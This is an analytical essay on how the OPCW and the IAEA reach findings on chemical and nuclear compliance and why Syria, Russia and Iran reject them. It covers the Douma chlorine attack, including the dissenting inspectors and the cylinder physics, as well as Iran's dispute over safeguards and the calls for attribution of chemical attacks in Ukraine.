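# When states reject the findings of the OPCW and the IAEA, and what this implies for a referee of AI training disputes

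## How the OPCW and the IAEA reach findings, and what it means to accept one

No international referee exists to rule when one state disputes another's account of a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). Evidence on whether the losing state would accept such a ruling therefore has to come from elsewhere. The OPCW and the IAEA have long inspected what states do with dangerous materials, and some of the inspected states have refused to accept their findings.

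The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn their nuclear material into bombs. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018. Syria's government at the time and its ally Russia said armed groups had staged the attack. IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at places where Iran had declared none, and Iran's explanations have not satisfied them.

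### Who investigates, who votes and who can impose a penalty

The OPCW's professional staff make up its Technical Secretariat. They carry out the inspections and analyses that the Convention provides for and assist two organs made up of member governments, according to NACWC's *Technical Secretariat*, a guide by India's national authority for the Convention. The smaller organ, the Executive Council, has 41 member states, supervises the Secretariat and promotes compliance. Its membership takes into account geographical balance, the importance of a state's chemical industry, and political and security interests, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. The larger organ, the Conference of the States Parties, includes all 193 members. It elects the Council and appoints the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat.

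The Conference has the power to penalise states. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, the Council first asks a state to correct a problem within a set time. If the state fails, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend its rights and privileges under the treaty, including its vote. In cases of particular gravity, the Conference takes the matter to the United Nations.

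At the IAEA, a Secretariat of inspectors, analysts and administrators does the technical work under a Director General, currently Rafael Grossi. The Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit, does the voting. The Agency's Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), reserves some seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology and has the General Conference of all members elect 22. Each governor has one vote, and the Board decides everything except the budget by a simple majority of those present and voting.

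Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials the Agency has supplied, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges by a two-thirds vote. These penalties have little effect on a state that does not depend on the Agency's help. Heavier measures have to come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them. The OPCW's members can strip a state of its vote on their own, but a serious penalty in a nuclear case needs Russia and China to consent or at least abstain.

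Accused states often complain that these bodies are not neutral. Their staff are meant to be neutral in the sense that they take orders from no government. Under the IAEA Statute, the Director General and his staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any source external to the Agency", and member governments promise not to try to influence them. The Director General's independence is limited, because the Board appoints him and he works under its control. The voting organs are not neutral in this sense, because their members are governments, which send diplomats with instructions. A vote of the Board or the Council reflects what those governments want as well as what the staff reported.

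### Four stages between a sample and a sanction

In public debate about these cases, people conflate four steps: measuring, attributing, judging non-compliance and imposing consequences. Different people take these steps at different times. In the Douma case, the first two were unusually easy to tell apart because the OPCW gave them to separate teams.

A finding is a conclusion of fact that a technical body reports. The first finding on Douma came from the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), whose task was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who had used them. On 1 March 2019 it reported "reasonable grounds" for concluding that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was likely chlorine. International commissions of inquiry use this standard of proof, which is lower than that of a criminal court.

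The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) is responsible for attribution, which means naming who carried out the act. The Secretariat set up the team under a June 2018 decision of the Conference. The IIT investigated Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. In its third report, OPCW (2023), it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Mi-8/17 helicopter of the Syrian Arab Air Force had dropped two yellow cylinders on the town, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people.

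The team went no further. "The mandate of the IIT is to establish the facts," it wrote in the same report, adding that it had no authority to make "final findings of non-compliance". It separated factual findings, which connect conduct to a person or an entity, from legal findings, which concern whether the conduct was wrongful and what follows from that. Oñate (2023), in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, repeated as head of the team that the OPCW bodies made up of member states judge non-compliance and the courts decide criminal responsibility.

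The separation between the second and third stages is clear in procedure but less so in substance. The Convention bans any use of chemical weapons, so once investigators have named an air force as the user, a state seems to have little new to argue at the third stage. The separation still determines who decides what. A team of specialists decides what it believes happened, and governments, which answer to one another, decide whether to call it a breach and what to do about it.

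The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, before the Douma attribution. The suspension came after the IIT's first report, which dealt with attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

The Iranian case has the same four stages, though their relative importance differs. Inspectors measured uranium particles of human-made origin at several undeclared locations, as the Board recorded in the preamble to its June 2025 resolution (IAEA, 2025). Attribution was hardly in question, because the locations are in Iran and a state with a full safeguards agreement (the treaty with the IAEA under which it declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check it) must accept inspection of all nuclear material on its territory. The dispute has been about where the particles came from and where the material is now. Iran said it had declared everything the agreement required, a position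 the Board called inconsistent with the Agency's findings.

The third and fourth stages took two separate votes. On 12 June 2025 the Board judged Iran to be in non-compliance. Reporting Iran to the Security Council required another resolution, as Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explained, and the Board passed it only on 9 September 2026. Even then the Board imposed nothing on Iran, because only the Security Council could do that. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged action there unlikely because Russia and China oppose it. The previous report of this kind, in 2006, led to a series of sanctions resolutions.

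Non-compliance is a formal judgement, by an organ of member states, that a state has breached its obligations. How serious the breach must be is less settled than one would expect. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, pointed out that the IAEA has no agreed definition of the term and proposed reading it as a material breach, meaning the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The plainest example is diversion, the moving of declared nuclear material away from peaceful use. (Carlson argues that the word should also cover material that a state never declared.)

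The Board does not have to prove diversion, however, because paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets it act when the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson traces this double negative to the negotiators, who thought inspectors were unlikely to catch a state diverting material and wanted the Board to be able to act when suspicion remained. The paragraph also requires that the state have every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board before it decides.

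The IAEA Board used the term "non-compliance" against Iran in 2025. The term is easy to misread because it can apply to a state that has built a weapon or to one that has only withheld records and access. Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 was cautious and described only what inspectors could check. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes its statement that the Agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material.

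The Board's judgement does not follow mechanically from the facts either. By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008 had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered those breaches very serious but did not find non-compliance. Carlson's explanation is that a failure to declare can come from poor training or a weak national regulator, and that the Board may be satisfied, on all the facts, that no diversion took place. This is a defensible use of discretion, but it means that two states with similar lapses can receive different findings, and the state with the worse finding will blame its enemies for it.

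In November 2026, the dispute over chemical weapons in Ukraine again showed that approving a report's method is a separate stage from attributing responsibility. Ukraine published a national report that accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered at the OPCW that month, praised the report and noted the Technical Secretariat's confirmation that the report's methodology met the Secretariat's standards. Britain then asked the OPCW to independently identify those responsible, acknowledging that the Secretariat's approval fell well short of attribution.

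### Four degrees of acceptance

A state can accept a finding in four ways. It can recognise the body's authority to investigate the matter, cooperate by answering letters, opening sites and handing over records, admit the facts, and change its conduct. Governments have done these in nearly any combination, without always doing the earlier ones first.

Iran recognises the IAEA but withholds cooperation. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed, but in the same exchange refused to discuss monitoring while it was under threat of attack. Iran has not renounced its safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026.

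Syria under Assad cooperated for a while without admitting anything. Inspectors from the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission visited sites in Douma and took samples on 21 and 25 April 2018, about two weeks after the attack and after Syrian forces had retaken the town. The government maintained that the event was staged, and it did not reply when the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team later asked for information about the attack.

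A state can belong to an organisation, pay its dues and vote in its organs while denying that one of the organisation's teams is legitimate. Russia is an OPCW member but does not recognise the IIT. On 28 January 2022 the Secretariat wrote to Russia asking for information on the origin of the weapons at Douma. Russia answered within three weeks, Oñate told the Security Council's members, but said only that the decision behind the IIT was *ultra vires*, beyond the legal powers of the body that took it, and that Russia therefore had no duty to help.

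Iran does not dispute that inspectors have been shut out of the facilities that Israel and the United States struck in June 2025, but it has not changed its conduct. Its ambassador told the Board in September 2026 that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and its president said that Iran would submit to verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Iran has conceded much less on the older question of the uranium particles.

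A state can also change its conduct without admitting to a violation. Assad's government joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile of chemical weapons under OPCW supervision, but it never admitted that its forces had used any. The change was large but incomplete. In May 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026), the OPCW found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria with the help of the government that had replaced Assad's.

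### The two disputes, 2018 to November 2026

In 2026 the disputes moved in opposite directions. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Eyon's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026), an article for Syria's state news agency, adds that the Executive Council acted by consensus.

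Iran's dispute with the IAEA has hardened over time. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) dates the inquiry into undeclared sites to 2018, and by the summer of 2025 the war had added a second dispute, over access. Iran and Grossi signed an arrangement for inspections in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared it void on 20 November, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of Grossi's latest report. A new war began on 28 February 2026. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

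- **2018:** The IAEA begins its inquiry into undeclared sites in Iran.
- **7 April 2018:** Chlorine kills 43 people in Douma; in June the OPCW Conference orders the Secretariat to identify perpetrators in Syria.
- **1 March 2019:** The FFM reports that someone used a toxic chemical, likely chlorine, as a weapon in Douma.
- **April 2021:** The Conference suspends Syria's voting rights over earlier attacks.
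- **27 January 2023:** The IIT attributes the Douma attack to the Syrian Arab Air Force.
- **12 June 2025:** The IAEA Board finds Iran in non-compliance; Israel attacks the next day, and the United States on 22 June.
- **2 July 2025:** Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.
- **9 July 2026:** The OPCW restores Syria's rights, nineteen months after Assad's fall.
- **9 September 2026:** The Board reports Iran to the UN Security Council.
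- **19 November 2026:** Western states press Iran at the Board; inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites.

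## Authority: who may name the perpetrator

In response to the Douma attribution, Syria and Russia argued that the OPCW had no right to name a perpetrator and that its team's evidence was therefore irrelevant. Such an objection concerns the source of a body's powers, which may be a treaty clause, a vote, or the consent of the accused. If the objection is sound, even a well-supported finding is not binding.

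### From the Security Council to a vote in The Hague

In 2015 UN Security Council resolution 2235 created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), with a one-year mandate to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia did not veto the resolution. According to al-bab's *Russia steps up its campaign to discredit OPCW investigations*, an article on a website about Arab politics, the JIM attributed three attacks in that first year to Syrian government forces and one, with sulfur mustard, to the Islamic State group. It reached no conclusion on five others. Russia reluctantly let the Council extend the mandate for a second year, but its UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, demanded that nobody use the JIM to criticise the Syrian government.

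In its second year the JIM took up two cases. It blamed Islamic State for a mustard attack at Um Housh that injured two women, and the Syrian government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed at least 74 people according to reports at the time. Russia had already rejected the Fact-Finding Mission's account of Khan Shaykhun, which the JIM used as the basis for its own. In autumn 2017 Russia vetoed a further extension, and the JIM closed.

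The governments that wanted attribution to continue turned to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. Eleven of them, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, requested a special session, which met on 26 and 27 June 2018. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists 152 participating states. Nine of them, including Russia, China, Syria and Iran, voted against adopting the agenda. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British draft, and none won more than 23 votes. The Conference then adopted the draft as decision C-SS-4/DEC.3, by 82 votes to 24.

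The opposition extended beyond Russia's usual allies. India, South Africa, the Philippines and Namibia voted against, as did Botswana and Uganda, which had voted for the agenda. Another 46 participating states voted neither for nor against. The British draft still received 77 per cent of the vote, well above the two-thirds of members present and voting that the Convention requires when consensus isn't possible.

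The OPCW's Conference gave the Secretariat a new power in paragraph 10 of its decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). It told the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators of the use of chemical weapons" in Syria by identifying and reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The paragraph covers incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use, and cases on which the JIM had issued no report. The Secretariat must report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General.

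The power applies only to Syria. For attacks elsewhere, the Conference adopted a weaker rule in paragraph 20, which lets the Director-General provide technical expertise to identify perpetrators if a state investigating a possible attack on its own territory asks for it.

The IIT began work under paragraph 10 in June 2019. Russia tried to delay the start and then opposed the OPCW's 2020 budget, which al-bab describes as an apparent attempt to deprive the team of money.

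### The case against the IIT, premise by premise

Milad Atieh, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, put the objection to the Executive Council in March 2023, seven weeks after the IIT blamed the Syrian air force for Douma. The 2018 decision, said Atieh (2023), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh*, contradicted the Convention, "was imposed through voting" and had the support of only 82 of the 193 members. He called the team illegitimate and said Syria would not deal with it. Russia's letter to the IIT a year earlier, which called the decision *ultra vires*, made the same point more briefly. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

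1. The Convention gives the Secretariat the task of verifying that states keep their obligations. It does not give it the task of naming who used a chemical weapon.
2. Blaming a state for a chemical attack is a matter of international peace and security, and the power to do so belongs to the Security Council.
3. A majority of the Conference can apply the Convention but cannot add to it.
4. The 2018 decision therefore gave the IIT no valid mandate, and no state has a duty to cooperate with it.

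Supporters of the 2018 decision can accept that a majority cannot add to the treaty. Under the Convention's amendment procedure, a single negative vote defeats a proposal, so if the decision amounted to an amendment, Russia's vote alone should have stopped it. The supporters argue that the Conference used a power it already had and did not amend the Convention. Atieh's complaint about voting adds little, since the Convention provides for votes, and his comparison of 82 with 193 counts absent and abstaining states as if they had voted against.

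The two sides dispute whether the Convention leaves attribution out. In the preamble to the decision, the Conference relied on Article VIII, mainly on paragraph 20, which tells it to oversee the Convention's implementation, promote its object and purpose, and review compliance. It also cited paragraph 40, which obliges the Secretariat to report doubts about compliance that arose during verification and that it could not resolve with the state concerned. It is a short step from these clauses to an attribution team, because the Convention bans the use of chemical weapons and nobody can review compliance after an attack without knowing who carried it out. The diplomats who make up the Conference have to rely on their technical staff to find out. The Douma report describes the IIT's role in these terms, as primarily helping the member states' organs to determine non-compliance.

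International lawyers call this an implied power. The International Court of Justice accepted the idea for the United Nations in 1949, holding that an organisation has the powers essential to its duties even if its founding treaty does not list them. Whether attribution is essential is open to argument. Russia and Syria can point out that paragraph 40 concerns doubts arising from verification, and that reconstructing a helicopter's flight is very different from checking a declared stockpile. They can also point out that in 2015 the states that wanted attribution went to the Security Council for it, as though the OPCW could not do it alone. But the OPCW had not previously dealt with a member repeatedly accused of using the weapons it had promised to give up. I think the implied-powers reading is better, because a power to review compliance with a ban on use would otherwise be nearly useless,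 but no court has ruled on it.

The claim about the Security Council is weaker. The Conference acknowledged in its preamble that the Council "bears primary responsibility" for peace and security, but that does not make the Council solely responsible. The Convention also requires the Conference to bring especially grave cases to the United Nations, and it could hardly do so without first forming a view of them.

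Security Council Resolution 2118 of 2013 had already required Syria to give personnel designated by the OPCW immediate access to any site or person that the organisation has grounds to think important for its mandate. The OPCW cited the resolution when it reported that Syria had kept the IIT out. Syria could reply that the duty covers only what lies within the OPCW's mandate, which returns the dispute to what the Convention allows. Atieh was at least consistent on this point, since he said that Syria had cooperated with the Secretariat in good faith for nine years and refused recognition only to the IIT.

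He was less consistent when he called the Douma report "clear evidence" that the team was illegitimate, because a report's quality has no bearing on whether its authors had a mandate. He also attached several pages of technical criticism of the report and accused the Fact-Finding Mission, whose inspectors Syria had admitted to Douma, of falsifying facts.

The history of the JIM is another reason to doubt that authority was the main obstacle. The JIM had the Security Council mandate that Russia later said was necessary, yet Russia rejected its principal finding and used its veto to end the mandate. The veto was lawful, and a government can believe that the right body reached the wrong answer. But a better legal basis for the IIT would probably not have made Russia or Syria more likely to accept its report on Douma. If only the Council may name a perpetrator, each permanent member can also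 prevent any finding against itself or an ally.

The vote also had a drawback. Before the Syrian war, the OPCW's members almost always settled matters of substance by consensus, according to al-bab, and the disputes over Syria ended that habit. Restoring consensus would have meant giving up on identifying perpetrators, which the article suggests is why Russia favoured it.

### Iran and the resolutions that came back

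Iran objects to the authority of certain UN resolutions and to any IAEA action based on them. In 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which ended six resolutions adopted between 2006 and 2010. Under a procedure known as snapback, if a party to the deal complained of significant non-performance, the old resolutions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not prevent the resolutions' return. Britain, France and Germany invoked snapback in August 2025, and in their view the old resolutions came back into force that September.

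Iran's mission in Vienna rejected this in a note on the IAEA's September 2026 report. Mehr News Agency published the note in Arabic. According to the mission, resolution 2231 cancelled the old resolutions in 2015, so Iran owes nothing under them and is not bound by demands that the IAEA's Board bases on them. The mission even objects to the title of Grossi's report because it refers to them. It claims the support of Russia, China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states, and points out that some of the Council's permanent members have rejected the revival, as Russia and China have.

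Iran's objection is narrower than Syria's. In the same note, Iran affirms its safeguards agreement and says that inspections could resume once the war ends completely and permanently. It rejects any verification that goes beyond the agreement, now or after the war. Iran thus judges each request from the inspectors by its legal basis. If Grossi asks for one piece of information under the safeguards agreement and another under a revived resolution, Iran can call the first request premature and the second unlawful.

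Russia and China let resolution 2231 pass in 2015 and so gave up their vetoes over snapback in advance. Russia therefore cannot say that Western states invented the procedure for the occasion, as it says of the IIT's mandate. Ten years later the parties still dispute who had authority, because they disagree about whether the conditions for using snapback were met. Iran says that the three European governments had failed to keep their own side of the deal, and Iran, Russia and China all conclude that those governments had lost the right to complain. The Council had named no one to judge this question, and resolution 2231 requires only that the complaining state believe there has been significant non-performance. This made the procedure hard to block, but it also let Iran say that its accusers had acted as judges in their own case.

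### The call for attribution in Ukraine

In November 2026 the OPCW's members were arguing about whether to attribute chemical attacks to Russia itself. The incident with the best evidence was on 20 September 2024 near Illinka, in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), Ukrainian investigators concluded that a drone had dropped a Russian-made grenade containing CS, a tear gas, on a border guards' observation post. The Convention forbids using riot control agents such as CS as a method of warfare.

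Ukraine asked the Secretariat for technical assistance under Article VIII, paragraph 38(e). In November, the OPCW (2024) reported that its designated laboratories had confirmed the presence of CS in the Illinka samples. Ukraine (2026) told the Executive Council in March that the Secretariat had made three assistance visits in all. None of them examined who was responsible. The Secretariat wrote in a note to the Council, quoted in Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, that its mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

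In the national report it sent to all members on 17 November 2026, Ukraine traced the grenades from a state-owned Russian factory to a military arsenal and on to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. It also counted more than 14,000 cases in which Russia had used munitions with hazardous chemicals. The Secretariat approved how the Ukrainians had collected samples, examined digital evidence and kept the chain of custody (the record of who held each item from collection to analysis), but its approval did not extend to their conclusion about Russia.

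Eight days later, 34 countries and the European Union called for perpetrators to be identified "through the mechanisms of the OPCW", The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* reports. Governments on this side describe those mechanisms differently. The EU said that the OPCW "should exercise its mandate to attribute responsibility", in a statement carried by Interfax-Ukraine's *EU calls on Russia to stop using chemical weapons against Ukrainians*, which assumes the mandate exists. Ukraine's foreign ministry asked the organisation and its members to *establish* an effective mechanism, which implies that they still lack one.

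The 2018 decision fits Ukraine's wording better than the EU's. Its paragraph 10 applies only to Syria. In paragraph 19, which Ukraine (2025) quoted to the Executive Council, the Conference affirmed that perpetrators should be identified after any attack on a member's territory. It also stressed the value of an independent investigation by the Secretariat but did not order one. Paragraph 20 lets the Director-General lend Ukraine experts to help it name those responsible. If an OPCW team were to name them in its own report, as the IIT did in Syria, a new decision of the Conference would give it much firmer authority.

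Russia has so far responded by disputing the evidence. Its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Conference on 24 November that the accusations were "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated" and that Ukraine was the side using toxic chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev’s report on chemical incidents if warranted* reports that two days later he said Ukraine's 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel and on documents whose origin nobody could verify. In 2024 the Russian foreign ministry also criticised how the Secretariat's evidence was collected.

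The simplest explanation for why Russia has not attacked the OPCW's mandate in Ukraine is that the OPCW has not attributed anything to Russia there. Russia has also used the same part of the Convention. In July 2025 it asked the Secretariat for a technical mission under Article VIII to help investigate chemical attacks that it blamed on Ukraine, so it would be awkward for Russia to deny that the Secretariat may give Ukraine the same help.

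Both governments agreed to technical assistance when they joined the Convention, long before they were at war, and neither disputes that the clause exists. But that assistance only allows the Secretariat to identify a chemical and check a procedure, not to determine where the grenades came from. If the Conference now voted to create a team for Ukraine, it would be adding a power during a dispute, with one accused state in mind and against that state's vote. Russia could then repeat almost word for word what it wrote to the IIT about Douma, without discussing any samples.

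Paragraph 20 is harder for Russia to reject, because the Conference adopted it nearly four years before the full-scale invasion, for any member to use. Russia therefore cannot say that its opponents devised it for this war. But Russia voted against the decision that contains it, so the rule does not have Russia's consent.

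## Evidence: the dispute over Douma

Besides their legal objection, Syria and Russia argued that the OPCW had got the facts of Douma wrong, and two of the organisation's own inspectors doubted parts of its account. These arguments would matter even if everyone accepted the investigators' mandate, because they concern physical evidence: two gas cylinders, the holes near them, traces of chlorine in wood and concrete, and the condition of the dead.

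### What the two teams concluded

In April 2018 Douma was the last town the armed opposition held in eastern Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. Government forces had besieged the area for five years. On 6 April talks between Russia and Jaysh al-Islam, the group that controlled the town, broke down and heavy air strikes resumed. Reports of a gas attack appeared the next evening, and on the morning of 8 April Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender.

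When the FFM's inspectors reached Douma two weeks later, they took 64 samples in two apartment buildings, and a witness gave them five more. They sent a selection to two designated laboratories, which are independent and have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. In its report of March 2019, the FFM concluded that the chemical contained "reactive chlorine" and was likely chlorine gas. It considered two yellow industrial cylinders found in the buildings a possible source. The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019) reported that the FFM found no evidence of a nerve agent, which some parties to the conflict had alleged.

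The term "reactive chlorine" covers both chlorine gas and the active ingredient of household bleach. Combined with "likely" and "possible", it left room to argue that someone had faked the scene with a few bottles of bleach.

The IIT removed most of these qualifications in January 2023. It had reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40, and that both released chlorine gas. One cylinder broke open on the roof of an occupied three-storey building. The team identified the 43 dead by name, 24 adults and 19 children. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) had already reported that researchers working from public images counted at least 34 bodies in one apartment building. The other cylinder went through the roof of an empty building and leaked slowly in a bedroom, making the first people to arrive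 mildly ill.

### From the cylinders to a Syrian air force helicopter

The IIT reviewed over 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and laboratory data on 70 samples. It consulted ten outside experts, several of whom had not worked on the case before. It commissioned two independent models of how the gas spread, drop tests with replica cylinders, and a computer simulation of almost 80,000 trajectories.

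The IIT did all this without visiting the buildings, because Syria refused it access. It never examined the cylinders. Syria told the OPCW in May 2018 that it had stored them securely for its own investigation, and in July 2021 that an air strike had destroyed them. The IIT never received the results of that investigation. Oñate told the Security Council's members that his team had drawn no inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate.

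The team identified the helicopter by elimination. Fourteen witnesses helped it establish the time of the attack. Flight observers recorded no helicopters over Douma between 17:40 and 19:04, and then at least five of the Mi-8/17 type circling between 19:10 and 19:38. Of the seven airbases within range, only Dumayr, 32 kilometres away, was active at that hour. Five Mi-8/17s took off from there between 19:00 and 19:23, and the flight to Douma takes 8 to 15 minutes. According to the OPCW report, the Syrian air force had assigned seven Mi-8/17s to the Tiger Forces, an elite unit that took a leading part in the offensive and was operating from Dumayr.

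This evidence does not fully rule out Russia, whose air force also flew Mi-8/17s during the offensive and whose troops shared the base at Dumayr. The IIT wrote that it had received no conclusive information that anyone but the Syrian air force operated the helicopters seen over Douma. It also pointed to two earlier chlorine attacks, at Ltamenah and Saraqib, which it had attributed to Syrian helicopters dropping similar cylinders. The inference that the Douma helicopters were Syrian is reasonable, but it depends partly on an absence of contrary information. Syria and Russia were best placed to supply that information, and neither sent the flight data that the IIT requested.

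The points the IIT left out of its conclusions show how it applied the standard of reasonable grounds. At least two sources told it that officers at Dumayr had discussed chlorine munitions on the evening of the attack, and that the commander of the Tiger Forces had asked for them. The team considered the sources credible but did not use their account, which it could not corroborate well enough. It also declined to tie a reported radio call sign to the attack, to say whether one helicopter or two had dropped the cylinders, or to set out who gave the orders. Satellite images of Dumayr did not confirm that chemical weapons were there. A criminal court trying the commander would need most of what the IIT set aside.

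### The staging claim and the dissenting inspectors

Russia and Syria said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the attack with Western support to incriminate the Syrian army. They also said that a chemical attack would have been pointless for a government that was already winning. But people privy to the surrender talks told the IIT that pressure on civilians after the attack, together with threats of further shelling, had played a key role in Jaysh al-Islam's decision to give up the town.

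The IIT listed several claims that make up the staging allegation: that actors posed as patients and doctors on film, that someone brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere, that someone placed the cylinders by hand in existing holes or dropped them from neighbouring buildings, and that someone spread bleach or pesticide to leave chemical traces. A complete alternative account would need most of these claims to be true.

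The staging claim gained credibility in May 2019, when an internal OPCW document titled "Engineering Assessment" leaked. Ian Henderson, an experienced inspector who had examined the cylinders' positions, wrote it and concluded that there was "a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that an aircraft had dropped them. In January 2020 he told an informal meeting of Security Council members, by video, that by July 2018 the staff who had been to Douma had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had taken place.

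A second inspector, a scientist who had helped to draft the FFM's early report, complained to his superiors in a June 2018 email that an edited version of the draft overstated the evidence. WikiLeaks published the email in November 2019. In it, the inspector wrote that the laboratories had found chlorinated chemicals only at very low levels, sometimes one or two parts per billion, and that the edited text left this out. He also objected that editors had removed a discussion of how poorly the victims' symptoms matched chlorine.

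Outside critics attacked the FFM's method. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* argues that the FFM attributed every relevant observation to a chemical attack without considering any competing explanation. It also objects that the FFM interviewed new witnesses in October 2018, six months after the first round, without explaining how it had found them, and merged all the testimony into one account with no analysis of the discrepancies. The IIT worked as though the first criticism were fair. It wrote out rival scenarios, including staging, and tested each one, but it took the FFM's conclusion that someone had used chlorine as its starting point.

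### How the cylinders came to rest

Henderson's argument about the rooftop cylinder depends on how fast the cylinder was falling. Without air resistance, an object that falls from a height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. A fall of 16 metres gives about 18 metres per second, 175 metres gives about 59, and 500 metres gives about 99. With air resistance, the speeds are somewhat lower.

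Henderson modelled falls from 500 metres or more and found that the cylinder should have gone right through the concrete roof. It had stopped with its nose in the hole, so he concluded that someone had probably put it in a crater that was already there. The IIT's experts replied that he had given no reason for choosing 500 metres as the minimum, and that his result showed only that the cylinder had fallen from a lower height. They calculated that a cylinder falling from about 175 metres would hit the roof at 55 metres per second and, if it landed nose-down, make a similar crater.

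The experts are right that Henderson's conclusion follows only if helicopters never flew below 500 metres. Russia supplied that premise, saying that Syrian helicopters did not fly over settlements below 2,000 metres for fear of ground fire. The IIT itself had suggested, in its report on Ltamenah, that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce that danger by day. On Douma, it answered that the helicopter flew after sunset, and that pilots and military analysts considered a height of up to 1,000 metres feasible for the type. The altitude is still open to dispute because nobody has produced the flight records.

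The physical damage is better evidence than the trajectory. The cylinder's valve had sheared off, and the steel bars in the roof were bent inwards. Its paint was marked with a grid pattern that matched a metal mesh beside it. In a video shot soon after the attack, the exposed end of the cylinder looks white, and in photographs from the next day it is yellow again. The IIT interpreted the white coating as frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly and chills the metal. All of this is hard to explain if people had carried the cylinder upstairs and set it down.

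The bedroom cylinder is harder to explain. It lay on a bed, some distance from the hole in the ceiling, and its valve was largely intact. Henderson found no circumstances in which the deformed cylinder could have passed through the hole without breaking its valve, or then bounced sideways onto the bed. The hole was 166 centimetres long, and the IIT's experts put the length of the cylinder with its metal frame (the "cradle") at 167.5 centimetres before impact. But the impact had bent the frame's fins and torn its tail end, and they estimated the damaged length at about 150 centimetres, which would fit. They proposed that the cylinder went through the roof almost flat, turned, struck the floor slowly and bounced onto the bed. One of the FFM's experts had already described a similar motion.

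The IIT called this explanation plausible, which is weaker than saying that it happened. It also observed that the cylinder was no less likely to end up on the bed than in any other particular spot in the room. That answers the complaint that the cylinder's position was suspicious, but it does not confirm the bounce.

The simulations have a related weakness. In two runs with the same height and speed, a cylinder released at 101 degrees landed flat, and one released at 105 degrees landed nose-down. This sensitivity explains how two similar cylinders from one flight could land so differently. It also means that a simulation can match many possible landings, so a match alone is not strong evidence.

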